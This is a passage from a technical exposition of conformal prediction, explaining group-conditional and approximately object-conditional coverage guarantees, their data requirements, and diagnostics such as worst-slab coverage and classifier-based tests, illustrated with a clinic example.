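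P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁) | xₙ₊₁ in the cell) ≥ 1−α.

Vovk proves this for cells that may also depend on the label or on the fitted model. He grouped by label when he calibrated email and spam separately. A clinic could use the fitted model to group patients by the size of the drop it predicts.

A finite 95 percent interval requires at least 19 calibration examples in the patient's own cell. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, show that this is true of any rule that uses only the errors in the cell, ignores their order and involves no random numbers. Suppose such a rule gives a finite half-width t for some set of 18 errors. Add a 19th error larger than t and shuffle all 19. With probability 1/19, or 5.3 percent, the large error belongs to the new patient. The rule then gives t again, and the interval misses the patient's outcome more often than the 5 percent allowed.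 To give a finite interval with fewer than 19 examples, a rule has to use data from other cells.

Each cell is a small split conformal problem, so the exact law of coverage given the calibration data applies with m in place of n. If a clinic divides about 1,000 calibration patients equally, with α = δ = 0.05, it gets:

| Cells | Patients per cell | Standard deviation of a cell's coverage | Limit on a cell's miscoverage |
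|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.7 points | 6.2% |
| 5 | 199 | 1.5 points | 7.8% |
| 10 | 99 | 2.2 points | 9.0% |
| 50 | 19 | 4.8 points | 14.6% |

Each cell's limit holds with 95 percent probability on its own, so a 95/95 guarantee for all ten cells at once takes more data. If the clinic allows each cell a failure probability of 0.5 percent, it needs at least 104 patients per cell instead of 59.

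### The largest threshold

A patient can be a woman, a smoker and over 65, and the clinic may want 95 percent coverage in all three groups. It could make a cell of every combination, but ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells, most of them nearly empty. Barber and colleagues instead give each patient the widest interval that any of her groups requires. Their method covers every listed group with probability at least π:

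1. Keep the groups that contain enough calibration examples. The cut-off is a little below πn, so that a group with probability π or more drops out with probability at most 1/n. For n = 1,000 and π = 0.1, it is 63 patients.
2. For each remaining group, let N be its number of calibration examples and find the ⌈(1−α+1/n)(N+1)⌉-th smallest of their errors.
3. For a new patient, use the largest of these thresholds over the groups that contain her. The list always includes the group of all patients.

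Suppose a listed group G has probability at least π. If G stays on the list, every member gets an interval at least as wide as calibration on G alone would give, so the method misses at most a fraction α − 1/n of them. The possibility that G drops off the list adds at most 1/n to the miss rate. Coverage in G is therefore at least 1−α, on average over calibration sets.

The method often gives much higher coverage than required. In the clinic with steady and variable responders, the thresholds in large samples are 5.9 mmHg for steady responders, 11.8 for variable responders and 9.9 for all patients together. A steady responder belongs to both the first group and the group of all patients, so he gets the larger of their thresholds, 9.9, and his coverage is 99.9 percent. A threshold of 5.9 would have been enough for both groups, because 95 percent coverage for each kind of responder also gives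 95 percent coverage for all patients together.

### How flexible the groups can be

The list of groups can be infinite. For example, a patient might want coverage among all patients within any given distance of him. The list would then contain every ball in the space of objects that has probability at least π. Whether such a guarantee is useful depends on how flexible the groups are.

A class of groups *shatters* a set of objects if, for every subset, some group contains all the objects in that subset and none of the others in the set. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Ranges of body weight have VC dimension 2. Given patients of 60 and 80 kg, some range contains both, some range contains neither, and each patient can be in a range without the other. But any range that contains the lightest and heaviest of three patients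 also contains the third, so ranges cannot shatter a set of three. Balls in a space of d numerical features have VC dimension d+1.

One special set of objects can make the VC dimension large, so Barber and colleagues also define an almost-everywhere version: the largest m for which the class shatters almost every set of m objects. For balls, this is also d+1.

If the almost-everywhere VC dimension is at least 2n+2, where n is the number of training examples, the lower bound on expected length is the same for the restricted groups as for all groups of probability π. A method can therefore hardly do better than to raise everyone's coverage to 1−απ. With 1,000 training patients, this applies to groups defined by balls if the records contain at least 2,001 numerical features, as genetic data easily can.

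The number 2n+2 comes from replacing the population with a list of patients, as in the proof for all large groups. Half of the patients on the list have unusual outcomes. A sample of n+1 patients without repeats contains at most n+1 with unusual outcomes and at most n+1 without, so a list of 2n+2 is long enough. If a class shatters the list, one of its groups contains exactly the patients on the list with unusual outcomes, and the method has to cover that group. Draws without repeats are exchangeable but not independent, so the theorem applies to methods whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. For guarantees that require independent draws, Barber and colleagues can prove the result only when the dimension is much larger than n².

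If the VC dimension is far below πn/log²n, where n is now the size of the calibration set, the largest-threshold method gives a given patient nearly the same half-width as it would if the clinic knew the true distribution of errors in every group. This holds with probability at least 1−1/n. If the model is also accurate and the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution for every patient, the interval is nearly as short as the shortest valid one.

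For π = 0.1, πn/log²n is about 2 for 1,000 patients, 75 for 100,000 and 520 for a million. The theorem contains unspecified constants, so these figures only indicate a scale. Still, for 1,000 patients the two results leave open almost all dimensions between 2 and 2,002. Computing the largest threshold over an infinite class of groups may also be impossible in a reasonable time.

### Coverage as a weighted average

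Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid most of the excess coverage. They start from another way of writing object-conditional coverage. Let w be a function that gives every object a weight. Coverage is exactly 1−α at almost every object if and only if

E[ w(xₙ₊₁) · (1{yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁)} − (1−α)) ] = 0 for every w

where E is the average over training data and the new example, and 1{…} is 1 if the interval covers the label and 0 otherwise.

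To see why, let c(x) be the coverage at x. The left-hand side is then the average of w(x)·(c(x) − (1−α)), which is zero if c(x) = 1−α everywhere. Conversely, if the average is zero for every w, it is zero for w(x) = c(x) − (1−α). The average of (c(x) − (1−α))² is then zero, so c(x) must equal 1−α at almost every object.

Each weighting gives one requirement. If w is 1 for everyone, the equation requires marginal coverage to be 1−α. If w is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation requires coverage within that group to be 1−α. In the example with a 90 percent target, younger patients had 100 percent coverage and older ones 80 percent. The weighted error is zero when everyone has weight 1, but it is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.05 when older patients have weight 1 and younger ones have weight 0.

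Weights can also describe a different population. If w is proportional to age, the equation describes coverage in a population where the ratio of 80-year-olds to 40-year-olds is twice what it is at the clinic. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* points out that most relaxations of object-conditional coverage amount to requiring such an equation for a limited set of weightings.

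Since no useful method can satisfy the equation for every w, Gibbs and colleagues require it only for combinations of d functions chosen in advance:

w(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x).

For group coverage, each φ is 1 inside one group and 0 outside it.

### Quantile regression with the new patient included

The half-width g(x) is a combination of the same d functions. If the groups are all patients, smokers and people over 65, it might be 8 mmHg, plus 3 for smokers and plus 4 for people over 65. A smoker aged 70 would then get a half-width of 15. *Quantile regression* chooses the three numbers that minimise the total *pinball loss*, which for an error R is

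(1−α)(R − g(x)) if R ≥ g(x), and α(g(x) − R) if R < g(x).

Suppose the clinic raises the number for smokers slightly. The loss falls by 1−α times the increase for each smoker whose error is above g(x), and rises by α times the increase for each smoker whose error is below it. At the minimum, these changes cancel. With α = 0.05 and 100 smokers, 5 errors are above g(x) and 95 are below, because 5 × 0.95 = 95 × 0.05. The same balance holds in every listed group at once, even when groups overlap.

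But it holds only for the patients in the regression. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new patient, much as full conformal prediction does:

1. For each candidate label y, compute the error that it would give.
2. Fit the quantile regression to the n calibration errors and this one.
3. Keep y if its error is at most the fitted half-width for the new patient.

When y is the true label, the n+1 examples are exchangeable. Their weighted errors sum to zero, so the new patient's weighted error is zero on average. If the only function is a constant, the method is split conformal prediction.

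The balance is not quite exact, because the fitted g(x) passes exactly through some of the errors, typically d of them. The deterministic method counts these as covered, which gives, for every listed group G,

1−α ≤ P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁) | xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≤ 1−α + d/((n+1)·P(G)).

The lower bound holds for every distribution, but the upper bound requires the errors to have a continuous distribution. With 999 calibration patients and four groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10 percent of patients exceeds the target by at most four percentage points.

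A randomised version of the method removes the excess coverage. The *dual* form of the regression problem gives each example a number v, which is 1−α if the error is above g(x), −α if it is below, and somewhere in between if it is exactly on the fit. For every weighting w in the class, the sum of w(x)·v over the n+1 examples is zero. The method draws a random number U uniformly between −α and 1−α and keeps a label if v < U, which happens with probability 1−α−v. The deviations from 1−α therefore cancel, and coverage is exactly 1−α in every listed group, for every distribution. However, because U is random, two patients with identical records can get different intervals.

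Gibbs and colleagues prove that v never decreases as the candidate's error grows, so the method can find the largest error to keep by binary search instead of trying every label. Their guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. They don't prove a PAC guarantee, but in their simulations coverage given the calibration set stayed close to the target.

### Smooth weightings and the crime data

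With infinitely many functions, the regression could fit every error exactly, and the method would never exclude a label. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps g(x) smooth. Coverage can then miss the target by an amount that depends on the penalty and the weighting.

In one version, the penalty is a constant λ times the steepest slope of g. If a non-negative weighting w has steepest slope L and average value W, coverage under it is at least 1−α − λL/W. Suppose all weights between 50 and 110 kg are equally common, and the weighting w falls in a straight line from 1 at 71 kg to 0 at 5 kg on either side. Then L is 0.2 and W is 1/12, so coverage falls below 1−α by at most 2.4λ. Halving the distance to 2.5 kg doubles L and halves W, which makes the possible shortfall four times as large. A constant weighting has L = 0, so marginal coverage is at least 1−α. As the weighting narrows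 around a single object, L/W grows without limit, and the bound eventually guarantees no coverage.

Another version uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two objects are. With this version, the clinic can use its calibration data to estimate the deviation. Gibbs and colleagues tried it by predicting violent crime per head in American communities from population size, unemployment, median income, four racial percentages and two age percentages. They used 650 communities for fitting, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, with a target of 90 percent, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The unpenalised functions were a constant and the four racial percentages, and a penalised kernel covered all the features.

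Their method reached the target coverage both over all communities and when communities were weighted by their Black, White, Hispanic or Asian share, while split conformal prediction reached it only over all communities. Errors exactly on the fit produced about half a percentage point of excess coverage. For two weightings centred on particular communities, the method missed the target, but its coverage estimates closely matched the coverage on the test data. Localized conformal prediction had similar deviations, with no indication of them. *SpeedCP* (2025) makes the kernel version faster to compute and keeps its guarantee.

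A larger class of functions makes the intervals longer. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found that average length increased with each added feature that was unrelated to the label. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also reports that the prediction sets of Gibbs and colleagues were much larger than optimal in practice, partly because the guarantee is stronger.

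### Multivalid prediction

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) had already used quantile regression on group membership in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, but they did not include the new patient in the fit. Their method, BatchGCP, fits g(x) once to the calibration data, so a clinic could print the half-widths in a table. BatchGCP has a PAC guarantee that coverage in every group is close to the target.

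A second method, BatchMVP, also conditions on the half-width that a patient receives. Without this condition, a method could reach 95 percent coverage in a group by giving some members intervals that are far too wide and others far too narrow. BatchMVP finds the combination of group and half-width that contributes most to the coverage error, corrects the half-width for those patients, and repeats. Each correction lowers the pinball loss, so the process must stop.

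In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups, 15,000 calibration examples and a 90 percent target, BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly 90 percent in every group. BatchMVP's was within about one percentage point of the target, after about 46 corrections on average. The largest-threshold method covered nearly all groups more than 90 percent of the time. Results were similar for income predictions from Census data.

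The theorem for BatchGCP is far weaker than these results. It assumes that the errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, don't concentrate in a tiny range. Even with the most favourable constants, its bound on the deviation in coverage in this simulation is 190 percentage points, which is no restriction. Bringing the bound below five points would require nearly 80 billion calibration examples.

The method also needs many more examples than groups. Gibbs and colleagues found notable undercoverage when the number of coefficients was 5 or 10 percent of the number of examples. With that many coefficients, the regression overfits the calibration errors. In the simulation by Jung and colleagues, the ratio of coefficients to examples was 0.13 percent. Min and colleagues describe a version that includes the new patient in the regression and then calibrates the adjusted errors again, which guarantees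 marginal coverage.

For 9,999 calibration patients, a 95 percent target and 20 overlapping groups, the guarantees for a group that contains 10 percent of patients are:

| Method | Guaranteed coverage in the group | Over calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| Largest threshold | at least 95% | on average |
| Regression with the new patient, deterministic | 95% to 97% | on average |
| Regression with the new patient, randomised | exactly 95% | on average |
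| BatchGCP | no informative limit | with high probability |

*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) also aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability. It fits a weighted quantile regression and controls the coverage errors for all weightings in a class, where no weight exceeds a limit K. A larger K allows smaller groups. The corresponding bound by Gibbs and colleagues is Kd/(n+1), but it holds only on average over calibration sets.

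### Random neighbourhoods

A clinic can use randomly localized conformal prediction instead of listing groups. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) introduces this method and explains why its random centre preserves marginal coverage.

Suppose the patient weighs 71 kg and the neighbourhood has a radius of 2 kg. The method draws a random centre between 69 and 73 kg, say 72.3. It then calibrates on the m patients between 70.3 and 74.3 kg, using the ⌈(1−α)(m+1)⌉-th smallest of their errors. Given the centre, the new patient is a random member of the population between 70.3 and 74.3 kg, like the m calibration patients, so the rank argument applies. If the neighbourhood were centred on him, he would always be in the middle and would not be exchangeable with the others.

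Averaging over centres gives marginal coverage of at least 1−α. For a range of weights, coverage is at least 1−α minus the share of patients in the range who are within 4 kg (two radii) of either end, because anyone further inside gets a neighbourhood that lies entirely within the range. This bound holds for every range, so nobody has to choose the ranges in advance. In several dimensions, balls replace ranges.

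The bound requires a small neighbourhood. If patients' weights are spread evenly between 66 and 76 kg, limiting the loss of coverage to one percentage point requires a radius of 25 grams. This neighbourhood contains 1/200 of the patients in the range, so finding 19 neighbours requires about 3,800 calibration patients from that range. With ten features, a neighbourhood would contain about one in 10³³ of the patients in the ball. The bound assumes that the method misses everyone near the edge, so actual coverage can be much higher.

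The guarantee for ranges and balls holds on average over calibration sets and random centres. Hore and Barber prove a separate guarantee that is conditional on the training data.

Groups with complicated shapes suit this method less well. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) compares methods on four overlapping groups with curved boundaries. The paper's own method and that of Gibbs and colleagues had accurate coverage in each group, while random neighbourhoods and split conformal prediction did worse. The two accurate methods used one function for each combination of groups, so the boundaries were specified in advance.

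### Losses other than a miss

Group guarantees also exist for errors that differ in severity. Aldirawi and Guo control the average loss in each group, averaged over calibration sets, for losses that never increase as the prediction set grows. When groups overlap, they calibrate a prediction set for each group and report the union. For intervals around a common prediction, the union is the widest interval, as in the largest-threshold method.

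Their alternative calibrates the final set directly. It fits an adjustment for each group on separate data, then chooses one threshold that meets every group's target. The resulting sets can be smaller than the union, which may include more labels than necessary. But a single threshold can be too restrictive, and neither approach was always better in their experiments, which include diagnoses of diabetic eye disease.

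### Who chooses the groups

The theorems apply to any list of groups, so someone has to decide which groups matter. The head of a clinic may care about legally protected groups, while a patient may care about people with the same combination of illnesses. Each added group makes the intervals somewhat longer or requires more data. The clinic must also know whether a new patient belongs to each group, so it cannot use groups defined by race, for example, if it does not record race.

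The choice of groups must not depend on the calibration errors. If a clinic notices that its intervals often miss the outcomes of smokers in the calibration set and then adds smokers to its list of groups, the new patient is no longer exchangeable with the calibration patients. Gibbs and colleagues think that small adjustments of this kind are probably harmless in practice, but their theorems do not cover such adjustments. A clinic can safely look for groups in separate data.

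They did this for microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, where the task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. Image quality varied between experiments, but new images would not be labelled by experiment. They therefore used separate images to train a model that estimates the probability that an image came from each experiment, and used these probabilities as the functions φ. Coverage was then close to the 90 percent target across experiments and cell types, whereas coverage with split conformal prediction varied widely.

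Small groups are the most likely to be left out. Jung and colleagues used Census data with nine codes for race and defined groups for only the five with the most data. People in the other four categories still belong to the groups for men and women, but coverage is not guaranteed within their own racial category.

Guaranteeing coverage for a listed group gives some protection to the smaller groups inside it. Suppose patients under 25 make up 4 percent of the population and have 95 percent coverage. The misses in this age group then amount to 0.2 percent of the population. If smokers under 25 make up 1 percent of the population, all of these misses could be among them, so their coverage is at least 80 percent. For a subgroup that makes up 0.2 percent of the population or less, coverage could be zero. Listing smokers as a second group does not rule out low coverage for young smokers, because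 higher coverage for older smokers can offset it.

Groups that are not on the list may still benefit in practice. In the crime data, coverage improved for the communities with the highest share of each racial group, although the list did not include these groups of communities. But the analysts had prioritised race over age, and estimated coverage was below 90 percent for communities with many older people.

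## Coverage for most objects, and how it is measured

A clinic can also promise good coverage to most patients without naming any groups. The guarantee requires some minimum coverage at all but a share η of objects. The head of the clinic can use it to limit how many patients have poor coverage, though a patient can't use it to find out whether he is one of them.

### A bound from the average alone

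Colombo shows that every method with marginal coverage already has a guarantee of this kind. Let p(x) be the object-conditional coverage at x, so that 1−p(x) is the miss rate there. Marginal coverage means that the miss rate averages at most α over objects. If more than a share η of objects had a miss rate above α/η, those objects alone would push the average above η × α/η = α. This is Markov's inequality, and it gives

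P(p(x) ≥ 1 − α/η) ≥ 1−η

where the probability is over objects. For α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, at least 90 percent of patients have coverage of at least 50 percent.

This guarantee is weak, but average coverage alone cannot support a stronger one. Suppose a model's errors are below 5 mmHg for most patients and spread evenly between 10 and 50 mmHg for the other 10.5 percent. With a large calibration set, split conformal prediction misses 5 percent of all labels, all of them in the group with larger errors. Coverage is therefore 1 − 5/10.5, or 52.4 percent, for that group and 100 percent for everyone else. Only 89.5 percent of patients have coverage above 52.4 percent, so no higher level holds for 90 percent of patients. As the group with larger errors shrinks towards 10 percent of patients, its coverage falls towards 50 percent.

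The bound holds for every distribution. It doesn't contradict the theorem that coverage at every object is impossible for useful methods, because that theorem concerns η = 0, and Markov's bound already falls to zero when η decreases to α.

To guarantee 95 percent coverage for 90 percent of patients in this way, the clinic needs a marginal miss rate of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent. The same marginal coverage, 99.5 percent, guarantees 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up 10 percent of patients. The group guarantee implies the guarantee for most objects, because if patients with coverage below 95 percent made up 10 percent or more of the population, they would form a group with coverage below 95 percent.

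### What the variance adds

Markov's bound allows for the worst case, in which all misses fall on a few objects. If coverage varies little between objects, this can't happen. Let V be the variance of p(x) across objects. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that a quantity falls t or more below its mean to V/(V+t²). Setting this equal to η and solving for t gives Colombo's second bound: with probability at least 1−η over objects,

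p(x) ≥ 1 − α − √(V(1−η)/η).

If nobody knows V, one can insert its largest possible value. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean 1−α varies most when it takes only the values 0 and 1, so V is at most α(1−α) for α below one half. But this version never improves on Markov's where either is informative. It is higher than Markov's bound only if

√(α(1−α)(1−η)/η) < α(1−η)/η,

which simplifies to η < α. Both bounds are then below zero. For α = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is:

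| Share of objects allowed to fail, η | Markov | Cantelli, V unknown | Cantelli, V = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 73% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 51% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| 0.02 | none | none | 25% |

A known variance V of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, helps only when η is below 0.2. Guaranteeing 90 percent coverage for 90 percent of patients would require V to be below 0.0003. In the clinic example, coverage in large samples is 99.9 percent for steady responders and 90.1 percent for variable responders, so V is 0.0024. Cantelli's inequality then guarantees only 80 percent coverage for 90 percent of patients, although every patient has at least 90.1 percent coverage.

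### Two probabilities for one clinic

These bounds average over calibration sets. For a clinic that keeps using one set, Colombo combines them with the PAC guarantee of split conformal prediction, which adds γ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the allowed miss rate. With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, at least a share 1−η of patients then have coverage of at least

1 − (α+γ)/η.

Colombo adds the two failure probabilities and states the result as one probability of at least 1−η−δ, over a random calibration set and a random patient. Keeping them separate is more informative. The clinic runs a risk δ of drawing a bad calibration set. If the set is good, at most a fraction η of the clinic's patients have low coverage.

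For n = 999, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this formula guarantees 11 percent coverage. Using the exact limit of 6.2 percent on the average miss rate raises the guaranteed coverage to 38 percent. If the clinic uses rank 961, which gives a 95/95 guarantee, it is again 50 percent. To guarantee 95 percent coverage for 90 percent of patients, with 95 percent probability over calibration sets, the clinic would need at least 598 calibration patients and would have to use the largest of their errors.

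In Cantelli's bound, the guaranteed coverage also falls by γ, and V becomes the variance of c(D, x) across objects for the clinic's own data D.

### Estimated variances and sampling noise

Colombo estimated V on four public data sets: images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), forest cover types, crime rates in American communities, and noise from aircraft wings (Airfoil). On each, the experiments compared four methods at a 95 percent target:

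- standard split conformal prediction;
- errors divided by an estimate of the noise;
- calibration weighted towards nearby examples;
- conformalized quantile regression, or a similar method for categories.

Half of the data was used to fit the model. The rest was split equally among calibration, learning where the sets miss, estimating V, and testing.

Colombo estimates coverage at x as the share of the k nearest examples, among those set aside for this purpose, whose labels the prediction sets cover. Here k is the natural logarithm of the sample size, rounded down. The variance of these estimates over objects is the estimate of V. Its average over ten random splits was between 0.007 and 0.015 for every method and data set. With these values and η = 0.1, Cantelli's bound guarantees coverage of 58 to 70 percent, from which Colombo subtracts another 10 points for the calibration set.

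Much of this estimated variance may be sampling noise. If coverage were exactly 95 percent at every object, the share covered among k neighbours would still vary, with a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/k = 0.0475/k. That is 0.0095 for five neighbours and 0.0059 for eight. The crime data cover about 2,000 communities, so an eighth is about 250 and k is 5. If we replace 0.95 by the average coverage that Colombo estimated for each method, the comparison is:

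| Method, crime data | Average estimated coverage | Estimated variance | Variance from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96.9% | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Standard split conformal | 96.3% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Errors divided by estimated noise | 95.6% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Weighted towards nearby examples | 95.0% | 0.010 | 0.0095 |

The standard deviation of the estimates across splits was 0.003 to 0.004, larger than any of the gaps in the table. Quantile regression has the lowest estimate, probably because its average coverage was highest, which reduces the noise, rather than because its coverage is the most even. On the airfoil data, where k is also 5, the estimates exceeded the noise by about 0.002 to 0.004, so coverage there may really vary by around 5 percentage points.

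### Why no data set can confirm a small variance

Noise makes the bound more cautious, which is safe. The danger is variation *within* a neighbourhood, which averaging over neighbours hides.

As in the proof for large groups, a clinic whose patients all have different weights can't tell random misses from misses that depend on the last few digits of a patient's weight. Suppose its intervals miss 5 percent of patients. If the misses are random, every patient has 95 percent coverage and V is 0. If they depend on the digits, coverage is zero for 5 percent of patients and 100 percent for the rest, so V is 0.0475. The neighbour estimate is about 0.0475/k in both cases. An upper limit on V that may fail only rarely, whatever the distribution, must therefore almost always be at least 0.0475, even when the misses are random. With that value, Cantelli's bound is no better than Markov's.

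A prediction interval either covers or doesn't, so estimating its coverage at x means estimating the probability of a binary outcome given the object. Barber (2020) analysed this problem in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* She considers confidence intervals that must contain the true probability for a new object at least, say, 95 percent of the time, under every distribution. For distributions without atoms, she proves a lower limit on the average length of these intervals that does not depend on the sample size. If the prediction interval has 95 percent coverage at every object, this limit is 0.5. A distribution-free 95 percent confidence interval for one patient's coverage must then be at least 50 percentage points long on average, however many test patients the clinic has.

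Repeated objects would help, because two patients with the same object show whether misses cluster there. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the related problem of estimating the average label at an object. With n patients, the length of distribution-free confidence intervals can shrink to zero if the number of distinct objects is far below n², but not if it is far above n². For 1,000 patients, n² is a million, about the number of combinations of 20 yes/no features.

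Colombo's theorem for an estimated variance therefore assumes a known limit on the estimator's error at every object, and the paper acknowledges that finite data can't provide one without further assumptions. The neighbour estimate converges to the true coverage as the sample grows, but at no guaranteed speed. Even with a perfect estimator, at 1,000 evaluation objects and 95 percent confidence, the theorem adds 0.129 to the estimated variance, which is more than the largest value the variance can take, 0.0475. Reducing the addition to 0.01 requires about 166,000 objects.

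### Controlling the square of the miss rate

Lee and Ren, in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, build a limit on variation into the method itself. For training data D and object x, the miss rate is 1 − c(D, x). Ideally, a method would satisfy

(mean over D and x of (1 − c(D, x))ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1 this is marginal coverage. Larger values of k penalise high miss rates more heavily, and as k grows the condition approaches coverage at almost every object. Applying Markov's inequality to the k-th power gives

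P(1 − c(D, x) ≥ ε) ≤ (α/ε)ᵏ.

For α = 0.05, there is then a 90 percent probability that coverage is at least 50 percent for k = 1, 84 percent for k = 2, and 89 percent for k = 3. The probability is over the training data and the patient together.

In the clinic with steady and variable responders, the condition for k = 2 raises the common half-width from 9.9 to 10.8 mmHg, which increases coverage for variable responders from 90.1 to 92.9 percent.

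But those two kinds of patient are atoms, meaning that each has positive probability. If the objects have no atoms, the clinic can't rule out that the digits of a patient's weight determine the label. Each patient's miss rate is then 0 or 1, so the average squared miss rate equals the average miss rate, which must therefore be at most α². For α = 0.05, this requires marginal coverage of at least 99.75 percent. Lee and Ren attribute the difficulty to having only one label per object, which makes it hard to learn anything beyond the average miss rate.

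They therefore apply the condition to neighbourhoods. A weight function f is high near some centre and lower further away, and the *neighbourhood miss rate* is the miss rate averaged with these weights. The centre is random, for example the object of a randomly chosen patient. For k = 2, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a model and divide the n calibration examples into m = n/2 pairs.
2. Draw a random weight function for each pair, and one extra function for a hypothetical new pair.
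3. Give each pair a weight w, the product of its function's values at the two objects. Divide w by an estimate of the average product for that function, computed from the training objects.
4. For each half-width t, add up the weights of the pairs in which t misses *both* labels. Add the largest weight that the new pair could have, and divide by the total weight of the m pairs.
5. Use the smallest t for which the result is at most α².

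Pairs work because the probability of missing both of two independent patients from the same neighbourhood is the square of that neighbourhood's miss rate. The proof follows the rank argument. The m pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, and step 4 treats the new pair as a miss with the largest possible weight, so the threshold is never too small. The squared neighbourhood miss rate therefore averages at most α² for every distribution and sample size, apart from any error from using estimated instead of exact average weights.

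The method needs many pairs to produce a finite interval. If every patient has weight 1, the result in step 4 is at least 1/m, so a finite interval at α = 0.05 requires 400 pairs, or 800 patients. For k = 3, the clinic would need 8,000 triples, or 24,000 patients, and for k = 5 it would need 16 million patients. Small neighbourhoods raise these numbers. If each neighbourhood contains 10 percent of the population and weights are zero outside it, both members of a pair fall inside for only 1 percent of pairs, so k = 2 requires about 80,000 patients. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 with smooth weights that never reach zero.

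Tests of the method used 2,000 calibration examples and an 80 percent target. In one simulation, the noise was five times as large for the top fifth of objects as for the rest. When the score was the absolute error of a straight-line model, split conformal prediction covered too few labels in the noisy region. The new method had lower miss rates at most objects because its intervals were wider. When the score was based on estimated percentiles, the two methods gave similar intervals.

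This is expected, because the method only changes a single threshold that applies to everyone. It can't widen the intervals of variable responders without also widening those of steady ones. Lee and Ren warn that any method with a larger threshold can appear to have better conditional coverage, so they don't consider such comparisons very meaningful.

A simulation with ten features also met the target for neighbourhoods, but the neighbourhoods were very large. Each feature ranged from 0 to 5, and the widest weight function had a bandwidth of 15. When centred on one corner of the space, it still gave an object in the opposite corner 57 percent of its maximum weight. The real-data task was to predict the number of growth rings of 4,177 abalones from seven features. The estimated neighbourhood miss rate was at or below the target at almost every test object. With split conformal prediction,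 it was not.

### Worst-slab coverage

A clinic that can't guarantee the same coverage for every patient may still want to find where coverage is low. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) propose a way to search for such regions in *Knowing what you know*. A *slab* is the region between two parallel planes in the space of objects, such as all patients whose age plus half their weight is between 80 and 95. For a given direction, the *worst-slab coverage* is the lowest coverage in the test data among all slabs perpendicular to it that contain at least a share π of the examples. The search computes this for many random directions, typically 1,000.

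Two methods designed for more even coverage had higher worst-slab coverage than the standard method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a 90 percent target and π = 0.2, one was 3 to 5 percentage points higher and the other 5 to 7. In a simulation where Cauchois and colleagues could calculate the true coverage at each object, ranking the methods by worst-slab coverage gave the correct order.

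Its absolute value is harder to interpret, because the minimum of many noisy estimates is too low on average. Suppose ten separate slabs each contain 100 test patients and have true coverage of 90 percent. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the lowest of the ten is about 85 percent on average. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the error for all slabs together is at most of order

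√(min(d, ln N)·ln n/(πn))

for d features, N directions and n test examples, with an unspecified constant. The search therefore needs more data as the number of features grows. One could remove the downward bias by choosing the worst slab on half of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other half.

### Testing coverage with a classifier

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. For each test example, let Z be 1 if the prediction set covers the label and 0 if it doesn't. If coverage is 1−α at every object, the object contains no information about Z, and no classifier can predict Z better than the constant 1−α. A classifier that does better therefore shows that coverage varies.

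Their recommended measure, L₁-ERT, uses only the direction of the classifier's prediction. Let s(x) be +1 if the classifier predicts coverage above the target at x and −1 if it predicts coverage below. The score is the average over test examples of

s(x)·(Z − (1−α)).

If the classifier always predicts correctly whether coverage is above or below the target, its expected score is the average distance between coverage and the target. Each wrong prediction lowers the score. For steady and variable responders with coverage of 99.9 and 90.1 percent, a perfect classifier scores 4.9 points, one that misclassifies a fifth of each group scores 2.9, and one that predicts "above" for everyone scores zero. The expected score of any classifier is therefore a lower bound on the true average distance. This holds only if the classifier is scored on examples it was not trained on, which Braun and colleagues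 ensure with cross-validation. Because the prediction sets stay fixed, the score reflects c(D, x), the coverage with the clinic's own training data.

They compared measures on simulated data with eight features, of which only the first affected the noise. The target was 90 percent and there were 1,500 test examples. Standard intervals had the same width everywhere, while ideal intervals had exactly 90 percent coverage at every object:

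| Measure | Standard intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance from target | 0.098 | 0 |
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap between clusters and target | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

The cluster measure groups similar objects into clusters and averages the distance between each cluster's coverage and the target. It did not distinguish the two cases. Braun and colleagues' rule for the number of clusters divides 1,500 examples into about six clusters of 250, and sampling noise alone then produces an average distance of about 0.015. Worst-slab coverage was 11 percentage points too low for the ideal intervals, and the problem persisted with 50,000 test examples. Measures that compare coverage between large and small prediction sets also failed, because all the standard intervals had the same size.

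Braun and colleagues compared classifiers on eight real data sets. They measured each classifier's score as a percentage of the highest score found on that data set, averaged over test sizes. The best neural network scored 73 percent, LightGBM (a fast method based on decision trees) 69 percent, and clustering 34 percent. They recommend LightGBM as the default because it takes about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 examples on an ordinary processor.

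### Which methods have more even coverage

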